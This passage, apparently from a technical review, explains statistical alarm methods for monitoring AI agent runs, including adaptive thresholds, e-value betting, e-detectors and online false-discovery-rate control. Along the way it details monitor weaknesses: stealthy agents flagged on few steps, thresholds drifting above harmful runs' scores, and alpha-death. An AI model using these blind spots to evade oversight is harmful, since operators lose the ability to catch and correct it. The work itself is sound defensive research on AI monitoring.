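Adaptive conformal inference uses information about whether its alarms were right, which a control chart does not use when it updates its limits. Gibbs and Candès developed the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) for prediction sets, which are ranges meant to contain the true answer a stated share of the time, but the same arithmetic works for false alarms.

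Let $\alpha$ be the target false alarm rate. The monitor keeps a working level $\alpha_t$, which starts near $\alpha$, and sets its threshold so that a share $\alpha_t$ of the calibration runs exceeds it. After each harmless run, let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the run triggered an alarm and 0 otherwise. The working level for the next run is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

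where $\gamma$ is a step size. A false alarm lowers the working level and so raises the threshold, while a quiet harmless run does the reverse. With a target of 10%, a false alarm lowers the level by $0.9\gamma$ and a quiet run raises it by $0.1\gamma$. Nine quiet runs therefore cancel one false alarm, and the monitor settles at a rate of one in ten.

Gibbs and Candès prove a limit that holds for any sequence of data whatsoever. After $T$ harmless runs, the share that triggered an alarm differs from $\alpha$ by at most

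$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right).$$

The proof needs no assumption about how the data arise. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, so there are no alarms and $\alpha_t$ rises. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, every run triggers an alarm and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$. Over $T$ runs, $\alpha_t$ changes by $\gamma$ times the difference between the target number of false alarms and the actual number. Because the total change is bounded, that difference is bounded too.

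With a target and starting level of 10% and $\gamma = 0.005$, the step size Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the bound is $181/T$. After 1,000 harmless runs, it allows an average false alarm rate of up to 28%, which is a weak guarantee. After 10,000 runs, the rate must be between 8.2% and 11.8%, and after 100,000, it must be within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold fluctuate more. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the average false-alarm rate is within 1.9 points of the target after 1,000 runs. But three false alarms in a row would take the working level from 0.10 to $-0.035$. The monitor would then raise no alarms until at least seven more harmless runs had finished, and it would miss any harmful run in the meantime.

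*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this kind of guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream. The false alarm rate on a particular day can be far from that average. With the smaller step size, a new tool that made every harmless run look suspicious could cause 23 false alarms in a row before the monitor stopped raising them. Like the guarantees for a fixed threshold, this one doesn't cover power.

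Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting the volatility of 12 stocks. On four of them, the non-adaptive version strayed far from its target of covering 90% of outcomes, in one case during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed close to the target on all 12. Stock prices suit the method unusually well because each prediction can be checked the next day.

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extend the rule to errors that vary in size. Their rolling risk control can adjust a threshold $\theta_t$ directly:

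$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma(l_t - r),$$

where $l_t$ is the loss on run $t$ and $r$ is the target average. Suppose the loss is the share of a harmless run's work that an alarm leaves unfinished, and the team will accept 2% on average. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and a threshold of 0.80, an alarm that stops a run halfway raises the threshold to 0.824. Each harmless run that finishes lowers it by 0.001, so 24 finished runs cancel one that stopped halfway.

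The average loss again approaches the target for any sequence of data, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Conformal risk control, described in the previous section, requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, while rolling risk control requires only a bounded loss that is above the target when the threshold is very low and below it when the threshold is very high. In exchange, rolling risk control's guarantee covers only the long-run average.

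### What happens without labels

Both rules require a label for each run, harmless or not, before they can count an error. If harm is rare, a team can reduce the labeling by reviewing only the alarms and assuming that quiet runs were harmless. This would add little error, but with a 10% target and 1,000 runs a day, reviewers would still have to judge about 100 false alarms daily. Leong observes that labels for safety systems typically do not arrive in real time, and in some pipelines they never arrive.

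If the update counts every alarm as an error, the proof still works, but the update then controls the share of runs that trigger an alarm, whether or not those alarms are false. Suppose the target is 1% and the fleet completes 1,000 runs a day. Once the threshold has adjusted, the monitor raises about ten alarms a day, all of them false if no runs are harmful. If a change to the agent then makes 300 runs a day harmful, alarms surge at first, but each one raises the threshold until there are about ten a day again. At least 290 harmful runs a day then pass without an alarm. This rule can match the number of alarms to the time reviewers have, but reviewers can no longer infer the rate of harm from that number.

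Labels don't remove the problem entirely. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) points out that online conformal methods keep readjusting their thresholds and so have no certificate to preserve. A certificate is a guarantee that, with high probability, the error rate of one fixed configuration stays under a stated limit. Without that guarantee, an agent monitor could keep its false alarm rate on target while its threshold rose above the scores of most harmful runs, so operators need to track the threshold as well as the alarms.

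## The case for accumulating evidence with e-values

A fixed threshold flags a run based only on its worst step, so it treats a run with one score of 0.80 the same as a run with fifteen, although the second is probably more worrying. E-values combine the evidence from every step. Unlike with ordinary statistical tests, operators can check the total as often as they like without raising the chance of a false alarm above its limit.

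### The trouble with repeated looks

Someone who checks a stable model every day at p < 0.05 will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year. If each test pools all the data so far, the chance of a false alarm still grows, but more slowly. When an operator repeatedly tests whether a monitor's average score so far differs from its usual value, ten evenly spaced tests give at least one false alarm about 19% of the time, and a hundred do so about 37% of the time.

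Collecting more data does not fix this. The average varies less as data accumulate, but the test's threshold tightens at the same rate, so chance fluctuations keep bringing the average close to it. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which is about online product experiments, notes that the false alarm probability can reach 100% if data collection never ends. Its simulations included a more careful user, who stopped only when the number of observations also met the requirement from a sample-size calculator. After 10,000 observations, that user's false alarm rate was still more than twice the intended level.

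### Betting against the null hypothesis

E-values solve the problem by treating a test as a series of bets. In the version that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe, a gambler can buy a ticket for 1 unit of money before each observation. The payoff depends on what the observation turns out to be. It is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1:

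$$E \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{H_0}[E] \le 1.$$

That payoff is an e-value. A payoff of 8 means the gambler multiplied their money by eight at odds that should not have favoured them, which is evidence that the odds were wrong. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, note that the name is only about five years old, although statisticians have used such quantities for most of a century.

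The gambler starts with 1 unit and reinvests everything at each step. After $t$ steps the gambler's wealth is

$$M_t = E_1 \times E_2 \times \cdots \times E_t.$$

Each ticket must be fair given everything seen so far, so wealth is not expected to grow while the null hypothesis is true. A running product of this kind is called a test martingale. (Strictly, it is a martingale if every expected payoff is exactly 1 and a supermartingale if some are lower.)

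In 1939 Jean Ville proved that such a gambler is unlikely ever to get rich:

$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $1/\alpha$ or after $n$ steps, whichever comes first. No quitting rule can turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. Let $p_n$ be the probability of reaching $1/\alpha$ by step $n$. The gambler leaves with at least $1/\alpha$ in those cases, and wealth is never negative, so the expected final wealth is at least $p_n/\alpha$. Therefore $p_n \le \alpha$. This bound holds for every $n$, so it also holds with no time limit.

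A monitor that raises an alarm when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of *ever* raising a false alarm. For a 5% limit, the alarm goes off at 20. An operator who sees wealth at 15 can also ask a slower, better model to examine the run, treat the result as another bet, and multiply the wealth by its payoff. The guarantee still holds as long as the new bet is fair given everything seen so far.

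### Two flags or three

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of the steps in harmless runs and 40% of the steps in harmful ones. A good bet pays the ratio of the two probabilities. A flag multiplies wealth by $0.40/0.05 = 8$, and a quiet step multiplies it by $0.60/0.95 \approx 0.63$. The bet is fair in a harmless run, because

$$0.05 \times 8 + 0.95 \times \frac{0.60}{0.95} = 1.$$

The alarm goes off when wealth reaches 20. One flag at the start of a run is not enough to trigger it, but two raise wealth to 64. If the run starts with five quiet steps instead, wealth falls to 0.10. Two flags then raise it only to 6.4, and a third flag is needed to bring it to 51 and trigger the alarm.

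If steps are independent, the exact results are:

| Steps completed | Harmless runs with an alarm | Harmful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4% | 52% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 85% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 97% |

With a fixed threshold, the monitor would have to either alarm at the first of these flags, which would stop most harmless 20-step runs, or never alarm.

The false alarm rate is well below 5% partly because wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it. Ramdas and colleagues call this overshoot and consider it the main source of slack in Ville's inequality. A test that waited until step 20 and then raised an alarm if it found four or more flags would have slightly fewer false alarms (1.6%) and slightly more power (98%), but it could not stop any run before step 20, whereas the e-value test stopped half the harmful runs by step 4. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a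 review of statistical practice, notes that the loss of power depends on the betting strategy, how well that strategy matches the real effect and how long monitoring continues.

The guarantee requires the chance of a flag in a harmless run to be at most 5% at every step, *whatever happened before*. The steps don't have to be independent, but an overall average of 5% is not enough. If the monitor misreads one harmless command and then always misreads the next, a single mistake in the first three steps sets off an alarm.

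A benign shift can break the guarantee too. If a new tool raises the flag rate in harmless runs to 10%, wealth grows by 37% per step on average, and about 12% of harmless 20-step runs trigger an alarm. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the damage from assuming the wrong flag rate, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. In this example, a true flag rate of 6% raises the guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate for a 20-step run from 5% to 21%, although the actual false alarm rate would be only about 3.7%.

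Their own monitor for coding agents relaxes the per-step requirement. It combines yes-or-no conditions, such as a repeated action that fails again, into one flag. The flag rate, averaged over a run, may exceed the reference level in up to 10% of successful runs, which is added to the 1% error allowed for the betting. The reference level was 78%, so the flag was up most of the time even in many successful runs. Under their formula, a flag multiplied wealth by only 1.07, and reaching the alarm level of 100 took at least 73 flagged steps. On held-out tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones.

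### Guessing how harmful runs look

A team rarely knows what harmful runs will look like, but a wrong guess about them only reduces the test's power, because the bet stays fair as long as the figure for harmless runs is right. If the 40% is also right, the ratio of the two probabilities is the bet with the highest expected growth in the logarithm of wealth.

This bet can miss a stealthier agent. If the monitor flags less than about 18% of a harmful agent's steps, wealth tends to shrink because the losses on unflagged steps outweigh the gains on flagged ones. To guard against this, a team can bet half the initial stake on a flag rate of 40% and half on 15%. An average of e-values is still an e-value, even if they depend on one another, so the 5% limit still holds. In the worst case, one half loses everything and the other must grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold to raise an alarm. For an agent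 flagged on 40% of its steps, this delays detection by only about one step.

A team must decide the split before seeing the data. It should also avoid bets that can reduce its wealth to zero, because no later evidence could restore it. For example, a bet that a harmful agent never has a quiet step would lose everything after one quiet step.

Another way to get a valid bet is to define the null hypothesis as a limit on risk. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) does this for agents that retrieve documents and use tools. Its wealth grows when the measured risk of a step or run exceeds a target, and operators can check the wealth after a tool call or after a batch of runs. The team no longer needs to know how often harmless steps look suspicious, but it needs a way to measure the risk.

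### Turning any monitor's scores into bets

Most monitors produce scores, not flags with known rates. E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues developed, learns the bets from labelled runs. Its wealth after $t$ steps is meant to be

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1, \ldots, S_t)},$$

the probability density of the scores so far in failing runs, divided by their density in successful runs. The scores in a run depend on one another in complicated ways, so estimating either density directly would be hard. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. Let $g_t$ be the probability that a run will succeed given its first $t$ scores, and let $b$ be the share of all runs that succeed. Then

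$$M_t = \frac{1 - g_t}{g_t} \times \frac{b}{1 - b}.$$

The method needs only a classifier that predicts success. It trains a separate one for each step, using the runs that lasted at least that long. Logistic regression was enough in the paper's experiments.

For example, suppose 80% of runs succeed. A run that still has an 80% chance of success has a wealth of 1. If its chance of success falls to 50%, its wealth rises to 4, and at 10% its wealth is 36. The formula's second factor corrects for how common success is, which calibrated probabilities alone don't do.

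If the classifiers were perfect, this would be a test martingale and an alarm at $1/\alpha$ would be valid. But the classifiers estimate the behaviour of successful runs as well as failing ones, so the bets are not guaranteed to be fair. Small errors compound. If each step multiplied wealth by 1.05 on average in a successful run, average wealth would be 2.7 after 20 steps. When Schirmer and colleagues tested the $1/\alpha$ alarm on mathematics problems answered by two language models, it exceeded its false alarm limit for one of the models at both the 5% and 10% settings.

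Sadhuka and colleagues restore control of false alarms by calibrating the threshold. They train the classifiers on half of the labelled runs and calculate the highest wealth that each successful run in the other half reaches. They then set the threshold from these values, using the order-statistic rule described in "The case for a fixed threshold". This rule works for any score, so the false alarm limit no longer depends on the bets being fair. The quality of the bets now affects only power, and in their tests E-valuator caught more failing runs than the same rule applied to the raw scores.

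The calibrated version is therefore a fixed threshold on a better score, and its guarantee holds only if new successful runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. It loses the advantage that made e-values attractive for a changing agent. It also needs more data than a threshold on raw scores. One way to keep the overall false alarm rate below 5% is to aim for 4.5% and allow a 0.5% chance of an unlucky calibration set. That takes at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold, plus a separate set of successful and failing runs to train the classifiers.

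Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that one way to recover an exact guarantee is to assume that the scores at different steps are independent and come from the same distribution. Other techniques could then build valid bets from estimated ratios, but real agents' scores rarely meet these assumptions.

### When monitoring never ends

If the monitor resets wealth to 1 at the start of each run, the 5% limit applies to each run separately, and a fleet that completes 1,000 harmless runs a day could average up to 50 false alarms daily. If wealth carries over from one run to the next, the limit applies to the whole deployment, so the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5%, however many years the monitor operates.

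The second guarantee is much stronger, but a long harmless period makes the monitor slow. In the flag example, 100 harmless steps with five flags leave a wealth of about $3.6 \times 10^{-15}$. If the agent then turned harmful, the wealth would need 18 flags in a row to reach 20. At the expected flag rate of 40%, detection would take about 65 steps, whereas a bet started when the agent turned harmful would probably need fewer than ten. The guarantee also covers only the first alarm, not any false alarms after the operator has dealt with it.

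A team can shorten the delay without giving up the lifetime limit by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at different times. *When Your Model Stops Working* gives the bet that starts at time $\tau$ a share of

$$w_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau(\tau+1)}.$$

These shares add up to 1 over all future times, so the total is still a test martingale if it includes the money waiting for later bets. A bet that starts after the harmless period loses nothing during it. But later bets start with less, and a bet that starts at time $\tau$ must multiply its starting money by $\tau(\tau+1)/\alpha$ to set off the alarm by itself. At step 1,000, with a 5% limit, that factor is about 20 million. In the flag example, the extra growth required adds roughly 25 harmful steps to the detection time.

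*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) explains that when a monitor bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay in detecting a change typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The delay therefore has no upper limit.

### Restarting the bets

E-detectors avoid this growing delay by limiting the average time to a false alarm instead. Imagine that the gambler adds 1 new unit of money at every step and bets it from then on. By step $n$ the gambler has put in $n$ units, so if nothing is wrong, their expected total wealth is at most $n$. Shin and colleagues turn this into a definition. A non-negative process $M$ is an e-detector if, whenever someone decides to stop,

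$$\mathbb{E}_{H_0}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_{H_0}[\tau],$$

where $\tau$ is the stopping time. The alarm goes off when $M$ reaches $1/\alpha$. The gambler then has at least $1/\alpha$, so on average must have put in at least $1/\alpha$ units, one per step. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least $1/\alpha$ steps.

They offer two simple versions. Let $L_n$ be the payoff of the bet at step $n$, such as 8 for a flag and 0.63 for a quiet step. The first version, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, adds up the wealth from every starting time. The second keeps only the best starting time and is a relative of the CUSUM chart:

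$$M_n^{\mathrm{SR}} = L_n\,(M_{n-1}^{\mathrm{SR}} + 1), \qquad M_n^{\mathrm{CU}} = L_n \max(M_{n-1}^{\mathrm{CU}},\, 1).$$

Neither has to store past observations, and neither can fall towards zero during a long harmless period. In the flag example, the Shiryaev–Roberts total settles at about 1.7 during quiet steps. If the team will accept one false alarm per 1,000 steps on average, the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1,000. Three flags in a row raise the total to 22, then 182, then 1,462, which sets off the alarm whether the agent has been quiet for a day or a year.

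The CUSUM version needs four flags to reach the same threshold. A team that knew the normal distribution well could calculate a lower valid threshold for CUSUM. But when normal behaviour itself varies over time, Shin and colleagues see $1/\alpha$ as the only reasonable threshold for either version. They recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version in that case because its total is always at least as large as the CUSUM total, so it reaches the threshold no later.

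A stricter limit requires few extra flags. If a detector checks 20,000 steps a day and the team will accept one false alarm a day, the threshold rises to 20,000, and five flags in a row are enough to raise an alarm. But a guarantee on the average wait still allows some false alarms to come early. By the same argument as before, the chance of a false alarm in the first $t$ steps is at most $t\alpha$. With a threshold of 1,000, that chance is at most 10% for the first 100 steps.

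Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball scores. They assumed that the team's average points difference was normally at most $-1$ and that no game's difference exceeded 80 points. They did not assume games were independent or followed one distribution. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

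An agent's harmless behaviour could vary without invalidating an e-detector, provided that it stayed within the stated null hypothesis, such as a flag rate of at most 5%. If a harmless shift pushed the flag rate above 5%, false alarms could become more frequent than the guarantee allows. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the method to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown. A team using such a detector would not have to state a harmless flag rate in advance, but harmless changes in that rate could set off the alarm as well as harmful ones.

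## The case for a shared error budget through alpha-investing and online FDR

E-values that restart with each run limit how often harmless runs trigger alarms, and an e-detector limits how often false alarms occur, but neither limits the share of alarms that are false. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats that share, the false discovery rate (FDR), as more relevant in practice because it determines how much review time goes to real problems.

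A fixed false alarm rate can't control the false discovery rate (FDR). If every run in a fleet is harmless, a 1% false alarm rate produces about ten alarms per 1,000 runs, all of them false. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues point out in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) that the FDR then approaches 100% as tests accumulate. The traditional remedy is to divide the error limit by the number of tests, but a deployed monitor has no final number of tests. A team could split the limit among infinitely many tests by giving later ones ever smaller shares, but each test would then have very little power.

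Both remedies try to prevent even one false alarm, which is more protection than someone needs if they accept that 10% of alarms will be false. After 90 true alarms, ten false ones would still be within that limit, so the number of false alarms allowed grows with the number of alarms raised. Online FDR methods therefore treat all runs as one endless sequence of tests with a shared error budget, and every alarm adds to the budget.

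### Spending and earning

Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced the idea in 2008 under the name alpha-investing. Each run gets a p-value $p_t$, and the monitor raises an alarm if $p_t$ is at or below a test level $\alpha_t$ set beforehand. The monitor tracks a budget called alpha-wealth, which starts at the target error rate $\alpha$. Each test subtracts $\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)$ from the budget if it raises no alarm and adds $\alpha$ if it does. The level $\alpha_t$ must be small enough that the subtraction can't make the alpha-wealth negative.

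With a 10% target, wealth starts at 0.1, and each test at the 1% level that raises no alarm reduces it by about 0.0101. After nine such tests, about 0.009 remains, too little for another test at 1%. The monitor then has to use stricter levels until an alarm adds enough wealth for nearly ten more tests at 1%.

The original guarantee covers only a modified rate, which compares two averages:

$$\mathrm{mFDR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V]}{\mathbb{E}[R] + 1},$$

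where $V$ is the number of false alarms and $R$ the number of all alarms. This can be far lower than the FDR when true alarms come in bursts. Suppose a monitor raises a single false alarm on 99 days out of 100, and 1,000 true alarms on the remaining day, during an attack. For the daily alarms, the FDR is 99% but the mFDR is 8%. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced LOND and LORD, the first online procedures with a guarantee on the FDR itself.

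### LORD++, SAFFRON and ADDIS

The later methods are easiest to understand as running estimates of the share of alarms that are false. A harmless run falls below its test level with probability at most $\alpha_t$, so the sum of all test levels so far is a cautious estimate of the number of false alarms. Dividing by the number of alarms gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(t) = \frac{\alpha_1 + \cdots + \alpha_t}{\max(R_t, 1)},$$

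where $R_t$ is the number of alarms after $t$ runs and FDP stands for false discovery proportion. After 1,000 tests at the 0.1% level, the monitor should expect at most one false alarm. If it has raised ten alarms, the estimate is 10%.

LORD++, from Ramdas and colleagues' 2017 paper, chooses test levels that keep this estimate at or below $\alpha$. It uses a fixed list of decreasing weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ that add up to 1, and an initial wealth $W_0$. If the alarms so far came at times $\tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots$, the next level is

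$$\alpha_t = W_0\,\gamma_t + \sum_{j=1}^{R_{t-1}} b_j\,\gamma_{t-\tau_j},$$

where $b_j$ is the new budget that alarm $j$ releases: $\alpha - W_0$ for the first alarm and $\alpha$ for each later one. The monitor spends this budget over the following runs, most of it soon. The first alarm releases less than the others because the denominator of the estimate is already 1 before any alarm, so that alarm doesn't raise it.

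With a 10% target and the default settings ($W_0 = 0.05$), the first run's test level is 0.25%. If no alarm occurs, the level falls to about two in a million by the thousandth run. A first alarm then raises the next run's level to 0.25%, and a later alarm raises it to at least 0.5%.

LORD++ estimates false alarms by adding up the significance levels of all tests, including those on harmful runs, which cannot produce false alarms. SAFFRON avoids much of this overestimate by adding up only the levels of tests whose p-value exceeds a cut-off $\lambda$, then multiplying the total by $1/(1-\lambda)$. Suppose a monitor tests 600 harmless and 400 clearly harmful runs at the 0.1% level. LORD++ estimates one false alarm. With $\lambda = 0.5$, SAFFRON includes only about 300 runs, all harmless, doubles the total of their levels and estimates 0.6. This lower estimate lets SAFFRON use looser tests.

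ADDIS also ignores very large p-values, which *Online error control for platform trials* (2022) describes as discarding the weakest signals. This helps when harmless runs look safer than the calibration runs, because their p-values then cluster near 1.

These refinements matter little when harm is rare. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) found that SAFFRON and ADDIS improve on LORD slightly, and typically only when more than half the tests concern real anomalies. For an agent fleet in which nearly every run is harmless, LORD++ is the relevant method.

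### When runs depend on one another

LORD++ and SAFFRON control the FDR if each harmless run's p-value is independent of all the others. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee to positive, local dependence. Roughly, this means that a low p-value can make low p-values in nearby runs more likely but never less likely, and that p-values from distant runs are independent. According to Robertson and colleagues, the weaker mFDR guarantee requires only that the chance of a harmless run's p-value falling below its test level never exceeds that level, whatever alarms came before.

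Successive agent runs can violate all of these conditions. They usually share a calibration set, and an unlucky set makes every p-value too small. A bad entry in an agent's memory can affect every later run, so the dependence need not be local. An operator who changes the agent's instructions after an alarm makes later runs depend on earlier alarms in ways nobody can predict. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, list reused data and overlapping time periods among the common causes of dependence, and note that users often can't know its form in advance or test for it afterwards.

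Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, simulated 500 tests with a target FDR of 5%, in which each observation was correlated with others up to 30 places away. SAFFRON exceeded the target by a wide margin when the correlation was strong and real signals were few, the conditions closest to agent monitoring. LORD++ stayed within the target, although no theorem guarantees this under that kind of dependence.

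### E-values that tolerate dependence

E-values allow a guarantee that needs no assumption about how runs depend on one another. Xu and Ramdas's method, e-LOND, gives run $t$ the test level

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1} + 1)$$

and raises an alarm if the run's e-value $E_t$ is at least $1/\alpha_t$. The weights again add up to at most 1. Each alarm makes all later tests easier to trigger, because $R_{t-1}$ counts every alarm so far.

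Zhang and colleagues' e-LORD replaces the fixed weights with a share $\omega_t$ of the budget that remains:

$$\alpha_t = \omega_t \left(\alpha - \sum_{j<t} \frac{\alpha_j}{R_{j-1}+1}\right)(R_{t-1}+1).$$

Alarms never refill this budget, unlike in alpha-investing. They only make each unit of it buy a looser test.

The proof that both methods control the FDR takes one line of algebra. Add up the contributions of the harmless runs:

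$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \sum_{j\ \text{harmless}} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{E_j \ge 1/\alpha_j\}}{R_{j-1}+1}\right] \le \sum_{j\ \text{harmless}} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\alpha_j E_j}{R_{j-1}+1}\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \frac{\alpha_j}{R_{j-1}+1}\right] \le \alpha.$$

The first step holds because an alarm on run $j$ brings the total to at least $R_{j-1}+1$, and the total never falls. The second holds because $\alpha_j E_j$ is at least 1 when there is an alarm and at least 0 otherwise. The third uses conditional validity, which means that given the earlier alarms, $\alpha_j$ and $R_{j-1}$ are fixed and a harmless run's e-value averages at most 1. The last step applies the budget rule.

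For e-LOND, the ratio $\alpha_j/(R_{j-1}+1)$ is always $\alpha\gamma_j$, a constant chosen in advance. The third step then needs only an overall average of at most 1 for each harmless run, so the runs may depend on one another in any way. To give a comparable guarantee, the p-value version, r-LOND, has to divide the levels by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests and reaches about 7.5 by the thousandth.

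The method is already used outside monitoring. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) adapts a version of e-LOND to experiments where the number of treatments to be added isn't known in advance. Both uses still require real e-values, and Sadhuka and colleagues' estimated ratios, for example, are not guaranteed to be e-values.

### Alpha-death

Protection against dependence doesn't stop the test levels from shrinking. Suppose a team uses e-LOND with a 10% target and the weights

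$$\gamma_t = \frac{6}{\pi^2 t^2},$$

which add up to 1. The first run triggers an alarm if its e-value is at least 16.4. If the monitor has found nothing by the thousandth run, that run needs an e-value a million times larger. The table compares this with e-LORD when it spends a constant 0.1% of its remaining budget on each run.

| Run, with no earlier alarms | e-value needed under e-LOND | e-value needed under e-LORD |
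|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,640 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 164,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 16.4 million | 27,200 |
| 10,000 | 1.64 billion | 221 million |

In the flag example from the previous section, a typical harmful run of 20 steps has eight flags and ends with an e-value of about 68,000. From the 65th run on, e-LOND's threshold is higher than that. On the thousandth run, the monitor would need eight flags in a row from the first step to reach it.

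The test levels become so small that the monitor can hardly raise another alarm, which researchers call alpha-death. Earlier alarms raise the test levels, but not enough to prevent this with these weights. Even after 99 alarms in the first 999 runs, the thousandth run would need an e-value of about 164,000 to trigger an alarm.

With a constant share, e-LORD is e-LOND with different weights, which spread the budget evenly over a planned number of runs. The full method also raises the share slightly after quiet runs and lowers it after alarms. The results depend heavily on planning for the right number of runs. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 40% of the 1,000 tests concerned real signals. With an initial share of one over the number of tests, e-LORD detected 70% of the signals, compared with 24% for e-LOND. With an initial share of one over the square root of that number, e-LORD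 used its budget too early and detected only 16%.

A monitor that runs indefinitely has no fixed number of runs to plan for. If a team planned for a million runs, the first run would need an e-value of 10 million to raise an alarm. Planning for one month at a time, with a new budget each month, avoids this, but the 10% limit then applies to each month's alarms separately. In a month with no harmful runs, any alarm makes the false share 100%, so the limit allows at most a 10% chance of raising any alarm. Over time, such months could add false alarms that a 10% limit on a single long budget would not have allowed.

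### Forgetting old alarms

Ramdas and colleagues proposed controlling a decaying-memory FDR instead of ordinary FDR. It multiplies the weight of each past alarm by a discount $d$, slightly below 1, at every new test, so older alarms count less. When test levels become too low, the monitor abstains until the weights of past alarms have fallen enough.

Rebjock and colleagues object that a monitor that abstains will miss even glaring anomalies, and that nobody has shown the guarantee survives the restart. Their own rule never lets the test level fall below a floor. They control a smoothed version of the measure,

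$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V_d}{R_d + \eta}\right],$$

where $V_d$ and $R_d$ are the discounted counts of false alarms and all alarms, and $\eta$ is a constant. The lowest possible test level is then $\alpha\,\eta\,(1-d)$. With a 10% target, $\eta = 1$ and $d = 0.99$, it is 0.1%, however long the monitor has been silent.

This prevents alpha-death, but the 10% no longer limits the share of alarms that are false, as a reviewer would assume it does. Suppose no run is harmful and the monitor stays at its floor, raising one alarm per 1,000 runs. An alarm's weight halves every 69 runs, so the discounted count of false alarms averages 0.1. The constant $\eta$ in the denominator then keeps the measure below 10%, even though every alarm is false. In the earlier example of a million runs with 100 harmful ones, this floor alone would produce about 1,000 false alarms, against at most 100 true ones.

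A longer memory lowers the floor. Lowering it to nine in a million, for instance, requires a discount that extends the monitor's effective memory from about 100 runs to about 11,000. The floor then works much like a fixed threshold.

Rebjock and colleagues' simulations show the same trade-off. They generated 100 streams of 20,000 observations for each of several anomaly rates, the lowest being one in 10,000. As anomalies became rarer, the standard methods' power fell to zero. The versions with a floor still caught a substantial fraction, but more of their alarms were false. When the researchers plotted power against precision, the curve for their rules was close to the one for a fixed threshold. They claim their rules have an advantage because a user can choose the error target in advance, without labels. For rare harm, that advantage is smaller than it sounds because the target applies to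 the smoothed measure, not the share of false alarms in the queue.

Zhang and colleagues offer a decaying-memory version of e-LORD, which controls its error measure for dependent runs as long as the e-values are conditionally valid. It gives old alarms less credit but doesn't restore any of the budget used on old tests. For the same alarm history and the same shares $\omega_t$, its test levels can therefore never be higher than e-LORD's, and it sets no minimum for them.

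Another option is to limit the chance of any false alarm within a moving window instead of controlling the FDR, as *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) does for health monitoring. A team could then promise, for example, at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in any week. This limits how often false alarms interrupt reviewers, but they still wouldn't know what share of alarms to expect to be real.

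### How a burst of alarms loosens later tests

Forgetting also addresses the opposite of alpha-death, which Ramdas and colleagues call piggybacking. A monitor earns a large budget from a run of alarms and then spends it on a string of bad decisions. This can happen even if the early alarms were all correct. If a monitor catches 90 harmful runs during an attack, it can raise ten false alarms afterwards and still meet a 10% limit over the whole period. A reviewer who starts work after the attack may see only the false alarms.

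Early false alarms have the same effect, because every alarm adds to the error budget, whether it is true or false. Suppose LORD++, with a 10% FDR target and default settings, has raised no alarms for 10,000 runs. Its test level has fallen to about 1.6 in ten million. If a faulty update then causes ten false alarms in a row, the test level for the next run is about 1%, more than 60,000 times as high.

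As long as the p-values are valid, this does limited damage. Each alarm after the first adds test levels that sum to 0.1 over all future runs, so a false alarm leads to only 0.1 further false alarms on average, and these soon stop. But if a new tool makes the p-values of harmless runs fall below their test levels ten times as often as they should, each false alarm leads to about one more. Above a factor of ten, each can lead to more than one, so the number of false alarms can keep growing, whereas under a fixed threshold they would only become more frequent.

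With e-LOND, a burst of 99 false alarms makes every later test level 100 times as high as it would have been without them, although the shrinking weights eventually outweigh this increase.

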